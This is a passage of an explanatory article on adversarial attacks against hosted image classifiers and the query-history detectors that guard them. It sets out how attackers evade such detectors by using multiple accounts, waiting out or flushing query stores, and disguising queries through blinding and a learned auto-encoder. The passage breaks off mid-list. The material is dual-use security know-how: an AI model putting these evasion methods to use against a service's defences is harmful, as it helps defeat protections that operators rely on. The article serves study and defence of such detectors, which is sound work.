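# Adaptive attacks on query-history detectors for machine-learning classifiers

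## What is a query-history detector, and why do ordinary attacks trigger it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into dogs and trucks or emails into spam and the rest. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the sorting from labelled examples. A slight change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network mislabel it. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Formally, given a classifier f, an input x with true class y and a distortion limit ε, an adversarial example is any input x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ y. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

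Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and many papers scale it by the size of the image. The experiments below usually limit the distance to 0.05, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Under ℓ∞, this means no colour value in an ordinary 0-to-255 image may change by more than about 13.

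An attacker who has the network's weights (the white-box setting) can compute adversarial examples directly. The attacker calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error, and changes the input in that direction. But companies such as Clarifai and Google, which sell image classification over the internet, keep the weights on their own servers and return only an answer for each image a customer submits. In this black-box setting, the answer may include the probability of each class (*soft-label*) or only the winning class (*hard-label*). A *query-based black-box attack* searches for an adversarial example using only these answers.

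The service receives every query in the attacker's search. Earlier defences tried to judge whether each input was malicious by itself, with poor results. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed examining the sequence of queries instead. Their defence stores past queries and acts when a new one is too close to them. This kind of defence is called a *stateful detector*, or query-history detector. It is based on the claim that attackers send long runs of near-identical inputs, while ordinary customers rarely do.

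### Why attacks send near-duplicates

Query attacks differ a good deal in their mathematics, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides them into three operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step and locating the decision boundary. Most attacks use two or three of these, and each operation produces inputs that resemble one another.

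Gradient estimation produces the most. Suppose the service returns soft labels and the attacker holds a current image x. The attacker draws n random noise patterns u₁ to uₙ, shrinks each by a small factor σ, adds each to x and submits the n noisy copies. From each answer the attacker computes the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The estimate of the gradient is then

g = (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

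Noise patterns that raise the loss get more weight in this sum than patterns that lower it. The random parts tend to cancel, leaving a vector that points roughly in the direction of increasing loss. Because a gradient is a local property, the estimate is accurate only if the copies stay close to x. The attacker therefore uses a small σ, and the service receives a burst of almost identical pictures.

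The burst of queries is longer when the classifier returns only a hard label. The attacker then also has to estimate the probabilities, by submitting many variants of each noisy copy and counting how often the classifier returns the target class. Chen and colleagues list the default settings for one such attack as four noisy copies, 50 variants of each, and noise on the order of 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. Estimating a single gradient therefore takes 200 queries, and the images differ from one another by a few thousandths per pixel value.

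The attacker then moves x a short way along the estimated gradient, pulls the result back inside the distortion limit if necessary, and starts the next round from there. The default step in the same attack is 0.01. The second set of noisy copies therefore surrounds almost the same picture as the first set, and many attacks take even smaller steps as they approach a solution.

Attacks on hard-label services often start with an image that the classifier already assigns to a wrong class and work back towards the original. The line between the two images crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. The attacker finds the crossing point by binary search, repeatedly submitting the midpoint of the remaining interval and keeping the half that contains the boundary. The gap between consecutive queries halves each time, and after ten rounds it is about a thousandth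 of the distance between the two images.

Six attacks recur in the literature on these detectors:

| Attack | Answers needed | How it searches | Shared operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES (natural evolution strategies) | Soft labels; a label-only variant exists | Estimates the gradient from noisy copies and steps along it | Gradient, step |
| Square | Soft labels | Changes random squares of pixels, keeps changes that raise the loss, moves to smaller squares | Step |
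| HopSkipJump | Hard labels | Finds the boundary, estimates a gradient there, takes a step, repeats | All three |
| QEBA | Hard labels | Works like HopSkipJump, with noise from a smaller family of patterns | All three |
| SurFree | Hard labels | Skips the gradient and tries random directions for one in which the boundary lies nearer | Step, boundary |
| Boundary | Hard labels | Starts from a misclassified image and walks along the boundary in small moves towards the original | Step, boundary |

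In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured how closely attack queries resemble each other by running attacks against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between two randomly chosen ordinary images.

### The parts of a detector

A query-history detector sits in front of the classifier and leaves it unchanged. Feng and colleagues describe it as a pipeline with four parts. A *feature extractor* turns each incoming query into a compact representation, such as a short vector or a set of hashes. The *query store* holds the representations of earlier queries, either separately for each account or globally for all users. A *similarity procedure* measures the distance from the new representation to its nearest neighbours in the store. The *action function*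 compares that distance with a threshold. If the query is far enough away, the classifier answers it normally. If it is too close, the event is a *collision*, and the service either refuses the query (a rejection) or closes the account (a ban). The store also records the new query for comparison with later ones.

A loose threshold flags more attack queries, but it also flags harmless ones, such as when a customer uploads several photos of the same cat. The share of harmless queries that the detector flags is its *false positive rate*. Designers usually fix this rate first and then set the threshold to match it.

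### Four designs

The detector of Chen and colleagues, which later papers call OSD, uses a neural network as its feature extractor. The authors considered plain pixel distance and turned it down for two reasons. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes its pixel distance enormously, so an attacker could slip past with trivial edits. And the service would have to keep a full copy of every customer's image. Their encoder instead maps each picture to a list of 256 numbers, and they trained it so that similar-looking pictures land close together. Training used pairs: an image with a lightly transformed version of itself (a positive pair), and two unrelated images (a negative pair). The training objective is

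‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a positive pair, e₃ and e₄ those of a negative pair, and m is a margin, here √10. The first term pulls the positive pair together. The second pushes the negative pair apart until the distance reaches m, and then stops pushing.

For each new query, OSD computes the mean distance to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries and reports an attack if that mean falls below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they were all submitted as queries; Feng and colleagues give its value as 1.44. The choice of 50 is a compromise. Using more neighbours permits a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their queries further apart, but this gain levels off at about 50. It also lets attackers make more queries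 before they can be detected, because the detector cannot fire until it has that many neighbours to average. After a detection, the service closes the account and clears its history.

Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed Blacklight. They tested their first version on five attacks. The final paper, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, covers eight and adds a secret random offset to the first processing step. They wanted a single store for all users because attackers can open many accounts, and a global store for a busy service has to be fast. When they put a million queries into one OSD-style store, each new query took about 12 seconds to check. Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 for the classifier itself.

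The speed comes from replacing learned encodings with hashes. A hash function turns any string of data into a short number that looks random, always gives the same number for the same string, and gives an unrelated number if even one character changes. Blacklight uses one as follows:

1. It coarsens the image. It adds the secret offset (the salt) to each pixel value, wraps the result around at 255 and rounds it down into bins 50 levels wide. Very small changes to a pixel mostly disappear in this step.
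2. It lays the coarsened values out in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window is 20 values long for small colour images and 50 for ImageNet.
3. It hashes the content of every window, together with another secret value.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50. These are the image's fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if the fingerprint has more than 25 hashes in common with any single fingerprint in the store.

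The hashes behave like random numbers, so keeping the 50 largest in effect picks a random sample of the windows. The same window always gets the same hash, so two similar images yield nearly the same sample. An attacker without the secret values cannot predict which windows will be sampled. The service empties the store every day or two to limit its size.

According to Li and colleagues, the perceptual hashes that copyright filters use would not have worked for Blacklight, because they look for altered versions of the same picture and so also match different photographs of one object. One such hash flagged over 10% of ordinary Flickr photographs and 67% of frames from a set of videos. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of the Flickr photographs, 1.74% of the video frames, and under 0.1% of images in the four standard test collections.

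PIHA, a detector for images, uses a perceptual hash that its designers built for the purpose. According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA smooths the image with a low-pass filter, converts it to a colour format that separates brightness from hue, and computes a hash from local texture patterns in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. Like Blacklight, it keeps a global store and rejects the queries it flags.

IIoT-SDA guards a malware classifier for industrial devices connected to the internet. It rearranges the bytes of a program into a grid, much like a picture, and passes the grid through a learned encoder. It keeps one store per account, as OSD does, but rejects the query where OSD would close the account. The default settings that Feng and colleagues used for all four are these:

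| Detector | Features | Store | Comparison and threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSD | Learned encoder, 256 numbers | Per account | Mean distance to 50 nearest neighbours, 1.44 | Ban |
| Blacklight | Top 50 hashes of pixel windows | Global | Nearest fingerprint, half the hashes in common | Rejection |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash of 7×7 blocks | Global | Nearest hash, 0.05 | Rejection |
| IIoT-SDA | Learned encoder for program bytes | Per account | 11 nearest neighbours, 0.21 | Rejection |

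### Two noisy copies, worked through

For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in a row. Blacklight's default 20-value window fits along that row in 3,053 positions. Suppose an attacker makes two copies of the image and adds fresh random noise to each, using the default spread that Chen and colleagues list for NES, which is 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale.

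Each value then differs between the two copies by about 0.3 levels on average. The bins are 50 levels wide, so the two versions of a value land in different bins only if they fall on either side of a bin edge. If the salted values are spread evenly, this happens to roughly one value in 150, or about 20 of the 3,072. Each value lies in at most 20 windows, so at most about 400 windows differ. The remaining 2,650, about 87%, are identical in both copies and have the same hashes. A fingerprint samples 50 windows roughly at random, so about 43 of its hashes come from shared windows, and nearly all of those appear in both fingerprints. A collision takes only 26 matching hashes, so the detector catches the second copy.

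Li and colleagues derive a general version of this result. If two images each have N hashes, of which D differ, the chance that their fingerprints of size S have more than T hashes in common is at most

Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N−D, k) · C(D, S−k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T+1 up to S (or N−D, if that is smaller)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that a blind draw of S hashes from N picks up more than T of the N−D common ones. The authors also measured the collision rate on CIFAR-10 and found it close to the bound, with both dropping fast as D grows.

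With noise ten times stronger, at 0.01, each pixel value still changes by only two or three levels, but about 200 values change bins. Spread along the row, they disturb about three quarters of the windows. By the bound, the chance of a collision between this pair is then well below one in a thousand. In this example, the detector stops reliably matching copies at a noise level somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01. The difficulty for the attacker is that the answers to such widely spaced copies may not add up to a usable gradient.

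### What happened to unmodified attacks

Chen and colleagues first ran two published attacks, unmodified, against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned hard labels and was protected by OSD. Each run aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class within the 0.05 limit. Boundary needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. NES needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377.

Dividing one figure by the other gives about 51 queries per detection for both attacks. The rule needs 50 earlier queries before it can fire, so OSD was detecting the attacks almost as early as possible, clearing the history, and detecting them again about 51 queries later. Both attacks still found an adversarial example every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue from a new account after each ban. OSD forces an attacker to keep getting new accounts, so its value depends on how expensive they are.

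The Blacklight paper reports tests of eight attacks on four image tasks, using 1,000 starting images per combination (500 for ImageNet) and up to 100,000 queries per image. The eight include every attack in the table above except Square, with NES in both its soft-label and hard-label forms. Blacklight detected every run, usually after two to eight queries. Detecting Boundary took 18 to 42 queries on average, because that attack starts from an unrelated image and takes a while to settle into small moves. When the service rejected every query that collided, the *attack success rate*, the share of starting images for which an attack finds an adversarial example within its limits, was 0% for all eight attacks on all four tasks, even though the attackers kept submitting queries after rejections. Raising Boundary's limit to a million queries did not change its success rate.

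Some of those 0% success rates are stronger evidence for the detector than others. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on every image with about 1,200 queries when there was no detector, so the fall to 0% is substantial. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the label-only form of NES succeeded on just 1% of images even without a detector, so the detector could lower its success rate by at most one percentage point.

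Feng and colleagues independently repeated the experiment with 100 inputs per test and a stricter rule that ended a run at its first collision. All six of their attacks, which this time included Square, had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebaHQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The other two rejecting detectors did less well. Against PIHA, Square succeeded on 23% to 29% of images, and NES succeeded on 14% of ImageNet images and 39% of the portraits. Square's successful runs against PIHA took about three queries, which gave the detector very little history to compare with.

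IIoT-SDA performed worst against unmodified attacks. Feng and colleagues describe the successes of these attacks as few and low, but their results on the malware task include success rates of 57% for Square and 91% for SurFree. The malware experiments allow a distortion of 0.2, four times the image limit, which may partly explain these rates because it leaves room for larger changes between queries. Only Blacklight stopped every unmodified attack they tested.

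### What lies outside the detector's view

Some attackers can avoid sending suspicious queries by exploiting transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example that fools one network to fool others trained for the same task, even on different data. An attacker can train a substitute classifier, use full knowledge of its weights to craft an adversarial image, and submit only that image to the service. The service then finds no similar images in its stored query history. Chen and colleagues say that their approach cannot detect such zero-query attacks, and Li and colleagues say the same of Blacklight.

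Chen and colleagues built adversarial examples on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another that had no defence. The simplest untargeted method fooled the second network 73.8% of the time, while a targeted attack fooled it 18.8% of the time. Both teams recommend pairing the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples from several other networks. In Chen and colleagues' test, this cut the untargeted method's success rate from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the classifier's error on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

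A second blind spot comes from how the problem is defined. The detectors are meant to make it hard to find a misclassified picture close to a given one. An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that this takes about 13 tries with a classifier that is right 92% of the time, and no two of the photographs need to look alike.

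### Why a test with unmodified attacks is only a start

The NES and Boundary attacks send queries that are close together because small noise and small steps work well on a service that keeps no history. A test with unmodified attacks therefore measures how the detector does against people who do not know it is there. Chen and colleagues call their own test of this kind a useful but insufficient first step, and they went on to design attacks against their own detector. An *adaptive attack* is one whose designer knows the kind of defence it faces. Most published defences against white-box attacks failed once somebody attacked them with the defence in mind.

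An adaptive attacker can try several obvious ways around a query-history detector. One is to spread the queries over many accounts. Another is to disguise each query with a random transformation, which Chen and colleagues named *query blinding*. A third, which Feng and colleagues developed into a method called OARS, uses each rejection to estimate how far apart the queries have to be. The Blacklight paper tested a range of countermeasures but still cautioned that the design "is not future-proof", because an attack that no longer needs highly similar queries would get past it.

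## Does spreading queries over many accounts defeat the detector?

A detector with a separate store for each account, such as OSD or IIoT-SDA, never compares near-identical images that arrive from different accounts, so an attacker can evade it by spreading queries over enough accounts. Extra accounts don't help against Blacklight or PIHA, which keep one store for all accounts. However, a shared store has drawbacks, some of which affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

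### From queries to accounts

Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker may open any number of accounts, and assume only that each one costs something. They therefore judge the defence mainly by the number of detections before an attack succeeds, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

The detection rule sets an upper limit on the count. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming*, derive it for a detector of the same kind, which they use against attackers who repurpose a hosted classifier for a task of their own. If the detector averages over k neighbours and clears its store after each detection, the number of detections D in Q queries is at most

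D ≤ ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 3 and ten queries, the detector can fire on the fourth and the eighth, and the last two go unchecked. For OSD, with k = 50, the limit is one detection every 51 queries, the rate at which it caught the unmodified attacks. When all of an attack's queries lie close together, the number of accounts is simply the number of queries divided by 51.

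Dividing the actual detections by this maximum shows how much an attacker gains by making the queries less alike. The unmodified attacks score about 1, meaning no gain. Chen and colleagues' most effective attack against OSD was a form of NES that disguises each query with a neural network. It succeeded on 76% of images, with an average of 13,400 queries and 97 detections out of a possible 262. Each account therefore lasted about 138 queries instead of 51.

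Li and colleagues describe a reactive attacker, who uses each account until the service closes it, then moves to the next. In their example, OSD detected 6 of the attack's 328 queries and the classifier answered the other 322. A proactive attacker can avoid bans by first finding out roughly how many queries an account survives, say 50, and then sending only 30 from each. The same 328 queries would take 11 accounts instead of 7, but the service would detect nothing. The attacker could also reuse all 11 accounts once their stores had expired, so the average number of accounts needed per adversarial example would fall with each further image.

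The service can delay bans to make it harder to see which query caused them. One schedule that Chen and colleagues consider closes accounts only at preset query counts, each 10% higher than the one before. The attacker gets at most 10% more queries out of each account, which would reduce the 97 accounts to about 88.

### Why the published counts run from two to six thousand

Feng and colleagues ran six unmodified attacks against OSD on CIFAR-10 in 2023, moving to a new account after each ban. Their counts are far lower than those of 2019:

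| Source | Attack | Answers | Goal | Distance | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | NES | Hard labels | Targeted | ℓ∞ | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Chen and colleagues | Boundary | Hard labels | Targeted | ℓ∞ | 14,720 | 288 |
| Feng and colleagues | HopSkipJump | Hard labels | Targeted | ℓ2 | 1,063 | 21 |
| Feng and colleagues | QEBA | Hard labels | Targeted | ℓ2 | 948 | 19 |
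| Feng and colleagues | NES | Soft labels | Targeted | ℓ∞ | 861 | 18 |
| Feng and colleagues | Boundary | Hard labels | Untargeted | ℓ2 | 680 | 14 |
| Feng and colleagues | SurFree | Hard labels | Untargeted | ℓ2 | 146 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | Square | Soft labels | Untargeted | ℓ∞ | 67 | 2 |

The 2023 figures include one extra account and about 50 extra queries used to test the store type, as described below. Dividing the number of queries by 51 and rounding up gives the reported number of accounts for every attack except NES, where it gives 17 instead of the reported 18.

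Some defenders might still prefer OSD where it is hard to get many accounts. Feng and colleagues answer that attacks have improved since 2019 and can now finish with two or three accounts. The table supports this only in part. Boundary's count fell from 288 to 14 even though both studies used the same attack. The 2023 attacker accepted any wrong class, while the 2019 attacker needed a particular one. The distance limit was probably looser too. If the scaled ℓ2 distance is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, a limit of 0.05 under ℓ2 allows every image that the same limit allows under ℓ∞, and many more. For NES, the large difference is that the 2023 attacker received class probabilities, while the 2019 attacker had to estimate them from labels. OSD's designers tested it only on hard labels and left soft labels as an open problem.

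HopSkipJump and QEBA give the fairest comparison with the 2019 results, because both aim at a chosen wrong class and use only labels. They needed about 20 accounts, compared with 288 for Boundary. Better attacks seem to have made OSD much easier to beat, although the looser distance limit probably explains some of the drop. The counts of two and three accounts are for attacks that accept any wrong class.

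A defender might lower k so that each account can make fewer queries before it can be flagged. With k = 10, SurFree's 146 queries would use up to 14 accounts. Feng and colleagues argue that a defender using OSD cannot lower k without flagging many more ordinary customers. Lowering the threshold as well would avoid this, but attackers could then evade detection more easily.

### Waiting out the store, or flushing it

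No service keeps queries forever, so an attacker who waits long enough might need only one account. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that the attacker knows in advance which query would trigger a detection. A real attacker would not know this, so the assumption favours the attacker.

If the service keeps each query for t hours, an attacker can stop just before each detection and wait for the stored queries to expire. An attack that would otherwise trigger d detections then takes about d × t hours. With 97 detections and queries kept for 100 hours, one adversarial example would take 9,700 hours, or just over 13 months. If a customer constantly sent 1,800 queries a minute, Google's rate limit at the time, storing 100 hours of them would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost the service about 14 cents a month.

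If the service instead keeps each account's last N queries, however old they are, the attacker can push out the incriminating ones by sending N random images. The attack then takes about d × N queries, where d is the number of detections. With 97 detections and a store of 10,000, that is 970,000 queries. At $1.50 per thousand, they cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 for the 13,400 queries the attack needs without a detector.

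These figures also limit how much a ban can cost an attacker. Each flush costs $15, so an attacker has no reason to pay more than that for a replacement account. The service could raise this limit by making the store ten times as long. Each flush would then cost $150, and the extra storage would still cost less than a cent per user per month.

The attacker can also combine waiting with extra accounts. Using ten accounts in turn would cut the 13 months to about 40 days, with no bans. The estimates depend even more on the figure of 97 detections, which comes from the best attack of 2019. SurFree's 146 queries can trigger at most two detections. By the same formulas, an attacker who would accept any wrong label would need about eight days of waiting, or two flushes for $30. Neither kind of store adds much time or expense to attacks this short.

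### Telling the two kinds of store apart

The value of spreading queries depends on whether the detector keeps one query store for all accounts or a separate store for each, which the service need not disclose. Feng and colleagues observe that an attacker can find out from how the service responds. The attacker repeats an input on one account until it is flagged, then submits the same input from a second account. If the second account's query is also flagged, the detector must be comparing queries across accounts. If the classifier answers normally, the attacker assumes that each account has its own store. If the first account can repeat the input many times without consequence, there is probably no detector of this kind.

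Against OSD, the test uses up about 50 queries and one account. From the result, the attacker can decide whether to run an ordinary attack across several accounts or to change the queries themselves, which is the only option against a shared store. The delayed bans described above would make the first half of the test harder to interpret, because the ban would no longer come right after the detection.

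### The case for a shared store

Blacklight's shared store is meant to counter *Sybil accounts*, multiple accounts that one person controls under different identities. Li and colleagues cite measurement studies that found them to be common in online attacks. A defence that judges accounts must also answer many queries before it has enough evidence. OSD answered more than 50 before its first detection. PRADA, a per-account detector designed to catch people copying a classifier through its answers, needed between 111 and 115.

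In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with OSD on CIFAR-10, with attackers who kept going after each detection. OSD caught between 1.0% and 1.8% of the attack queries, and the attacks succeeded on 78% to 100% of images. Blacklight caught 69% of the Boundary attack's queries and at least 96% of those from the other four attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. OSD caught so few because it fires at most once every 51 queries, which limits it to 2% of them.

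Their other argument is that wrongly rejecting a query does less harm than wrongly banning an account, because the customer loses only one answer. Blacklight can therefore reject a query after a single match, while a service that bans accounts has reason to wait for more evidence.

Putting everyone's queries into one OSD-style account would have the same effect in theory, but the search is too slow, taking 12 seconds per query with a million stored images. Li and colleagues found that PRADA would also be too slow, adding 68 times the classifier's running time. PRADA would also lose accuracy, because it uses the overall distribution of distances between queries, and one more query hardly changes a distribution built from a million.

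Blacklight empties its store every day or two, so an attacker can still wait. Li and colleagues simulated one who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. They ran each of five attacks 100 times on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Resets needed | Total queries | Time with daily resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,092 | 1,125 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 2,285 | 6,160 | 6 years |
| ECO (soft-label search without gradients) | 5,132 | 5,133 | 14 years |
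| NES, soft labels | 11,471 | 12,695 | 31 years |
| NES, hard labels | 65,837 | 67,099 | 180 years |

HopSkipJump, the fastest attack, got barely one query per day past Blacklight. Against OSD, the same attacker gets 50 queries per account in each period before the query store is cleared. This difference accounts for most of Blacklight's advantage over OSD against a patient attacker.

The three-year figure applies to attacks that wait but otherwise behave as usual, so it would shrink if the attacker also made the queries less similar to one another. It also depends on the length of the attack, and SurFree was not among the five attacks. SurFree needed about 100 queries against OSD, leaving out the store test, so at one query a day it would finish in a little over three months. Waiting delays each adversarial example, but an attacker could still work on hundreds of unrelated images at once,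 sending one query per image per day, because unrelated images rarely collide.

### Hiding attack queries among harmless ones

An attacker could also hide the attack among ordinary queries. Whether this works depends on what the detector measures. PRADA is vulnerable because it is based on the assumption that distances between a normal customer's images follow a bell curve, and it flags accounts whose distances do not. Chen and colleagues, citing PRADA's paper, note that an attacker can add dummy queries until the distances fit the curve again.

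OSD and Blacklight look for close neighbours, and adding unrelated images does not move a neighbour further away. Harmless queries help an attacker against OSD only if its store has a fixed length, because they then push the attack queries out. They do not help against Blacklight, which clears its store on a schedule, regardless of how many queries it holds.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) assume that an attacker may mix attack queries with harmless ones and send them from several accounts, so the defender receives one long stream without knowing what share of it, if any, belongs to an attack. To simulate this, they shuffled 5,000 ordinary images with 2,000 stills from video cameras and inserted the first 50 queries of an attack in their original order. They did this for five attacks, including Boundary, HopSkipJump and Square.

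Blacklight, used as a baseline with its recommended settings, still caught an average of 97% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. Mixing in harmless images therefore did little to hide the attacks from a shared store. But Blacklight also flagged 31% of the harmless queries on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, and most of these false positives were camera stills.

### What a shared store costs

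Memory is the smaller of the two problems. Li and colleagues estimate that the detector needs about 2 gigabytes per million queries, which they call negligible for a modern server. They cite Facebook's content moderation, which processes about 300 million images a day. Storing one day of queries at that volume would take about 600 gigabytes. Storing a week would take about 4 terabytes, and the waiting attacker would then need about 21 years instead of three.

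A larger store also produces more false alarms, because the detector rejects any query that matches a stored fingerprint. Feng and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.2% on about a million small photographs. If that rate held at 300 million images a day, the service would refuse 600,000 harmless images daily.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what customers send. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Blacklight's designers had reported false alarms on only 1.74% of video frames. The two results are hard to compare directly, since one is a share of sequences and the other a share of frames, and a fixed camera produces more repetition than most video. The 31% and 42% above also depend on the mixture that Lee and colleagues chose, in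 which 29% of the harmless images were camera stills. Still, a service with many surveillance customers should expect rates much closer to those two figures than to 0.2%.

A per-account store would also flag similar stills from a fixed camera if the customer sent enough of them, but only a shared store can raise a false alarm because of a stranger's queries. If two people upload the same popular photograph on the same day, the fingerprints are identical and Blacklight rejects the second upload, although neither person has sent anything twice. The second person can then infer from the rejection that somebody else has submitted a nearly identical image since the last reset.

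## Why does disguising each query usually fail?

Using extra accounts doesn't help when the detector stores all accounts' queries together, so the attacker has to change the queries. In *query blinding*, the attacker transforms each image before sending it, to try to make the queries look unrelated to one another. The attacker then uses the classifier's answer in the search as if it were the answer for the untransformed image.

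Chen and colleagues define the method with two functions. A randomised *blinding function* b turns the image x into one or more substitutes:

b(x; r) = {x′₀, x′₁, …, x′ₙ}, with ‖x′ᵢ − x‖ ≥ ε for every i

Here r is a fresh random draw, and ε is the minimum distance between a substitute and x, not the distortion limit. A *revealing function* then estimates f(x) from the answers f(x′₀), …, f(x′ₙ). The term "query blinding" comes from blind signatures, a cryptographic method in which someone signs a disguised message and its owner later removes the disguise exactly, leaving a valid signature on the original. In query blinding, the attacker recovers only an estimate of f(x).

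In most published tests, the blinding function produces a single substitute query, and the revealing function passes on the classifier's answer unchanged. This relies on the classifier giving much the same answer for a slightly rotated or brightened image of a dog as for the original.

### Simple image transformations

Chen and colleagues tried eight transformations in the label-only NES attack, which submits several variants of each noisy copy of an image. They made these variants with the transformations instead of tiny random noise, and cut the number per copy from 50 to two so that fewer near-duplicates would reach the store. They tuned each transformation to move the image an ℓ2 distance of about 2.32, not scaled by image size. For comparison, adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77.

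These are the results against OSD, with 100 images per row and averages taken over the successful runs:

| Transformation | Range | Success | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds one amount, up to ±0.09, to all values | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Scaling of values | Multiplies all values by 0.83 to 1.17 | 27% | 12,600 | 246 |
| Contrast | Multiplies contrast by 0.55 to 1 | 23% | 11,200 | 219 |
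| Rotation | Up to about 3 degrees | 7% | 10,200 | 198 |
| Crop and resize | Trims up to 4% from each edge | 7% | 6,130 | 119 |
| Translation | Up to 0.45 of a pixel | 4% | 6,710 | 131 |
| Uniform noise | Up to ±0.064 per value | 1% | 15,700 | 308 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.095 per value | 0% | – | – |

In every row, the number of reported detections is within two of the number of queries divided by 51. OSD therefore fired about as often as it could, and the transformations hid nothing at this strength. A detector using plain pixel distance did just as well because its threshold of 5.07 was far above the 2.32 that the transformations added.

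Brightness blinding still needed far fewer accounts than unmodified NES, which triggered 6,377 detections. It needed fewer because the attack was shorter. With two variants per copy, each gradient estimate takes 8 queries instead of 200. When Chen and colleagues went back to 50 variants and allowed up to five million queries, scaling succeeded on 83% of images and rotation on 50%, but scaling triggered about 6,600 detections.

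They also tested stronger versions of the three best transformations, tuned to a distance of 5.10, just above the pixel threshold. The brightness attack now succeeded on 43% of images with 24,500 queries. A pixel-distance detector would have fired 60 times, but OSD's learned encoder fired 481 times, again the maximum. Results were similar for scaling and contrast, where the encoder produced 504 and 375 detections, against 88 and 85 for pixel distance.

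This comparison favours the defender, because the designers had trained the encoder on the same eight kinds of transformation, and an attacker can use others.

### A learned disguise

The neural network behind Chen and colleagues' most effective attack is an *auto-encoder*, which takes in an image and puts out an image, normally a close copy of the input. They trained a randomised one, α, to change the picture as much as possible without changing its classification. For each image x, training minimises

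H(f(α(x; r)), f(x)) − c · min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², d²)

The first term, the cross-entropy H, is large when the classifier's answer for the disguised image differs from its answer for the original. The second term rewards the network when two disguised versions of the same image, made with different random draws r₁ and r₂, are far apart. The reward stops growing once they are a distance d apart, since pushing them further apart would only damage the picture. The constant c, which weights the two terms against each other, was set to 1. The team tried values of d from 2 to 20 and chose 10, about twice the pixel threshold.

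The attacker cannot train against the hosted classifier without querying it, so Chen and colleagues trained against a substitute, which they had trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images.

The auto-encoder disguise gave NES its 76% success rate with 97 detections. With plain pixel distance, the detector would have fired only 12 times, about once every 1,100 queries. The auto-encoder had learned to produce large pixel distances, but the detector's encoder still recognised many of its outputs as versions of one picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train the auto-encoder to fool a substitute encoder as well, and that a defender could train the real encoder against such an auto-encoder, but they tested neither idea.

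### Choosing queries that lie far apart

Random disguises sometimes produce similar images by chance. As in the birthday paradox, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of images, so near-matches become common in a long attack. Before sending each new disguised image, an attacker can simply compare it with those already sent and generate another if it is too close.

Chen and colleagues found a better method, which generates all the candidates in advance. It treats each candidate as a point in a graph and connects any two that are closer than the detection threshold. The attacker wants the largest set of points with no connections between them, called a *maximum independent set*. Finding it exactly is impractical for large graphs, and even a guaranteed approximation is hard to find, but simple approximate methods found sets twice as large on average as the draw-again method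 did.

The graph uses pixel distance because the attacker does not have OSD's encoder. The selection still reduced the number of detections. The selection is stricter than OSD requires, because OSD averages over 50 neighbours, so a single close pair does not trigger it.

### Blinding other searches

NES can absorb some error because it averages over many answers. Boundary does not average this way, and blinding hurt it more. Brightness blinding cut Boundary's success rate from 100% to 2%, and OSD still fired at its maximum rate. With auto-encoder blinding, Boundary's success rate was 61% and it triggered 240 detections, only 48 fewer than the unmodified attack.

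The Boundary attack sets its step size according to how often recent answers were favourable. Blinding the queries made those answers unreliable. This gave the attack a wrong estimate of the decision boundary's shape, so it shrank its steps too far and stalled before it came within the distortion limit.

Chen and colleagues also tried a hybrid attack that needs no run of similar queries. It works as follows:

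1. The attacker adds heavy noise to the picture, at least 0.09 per value, and queries these distant versions for their labels.
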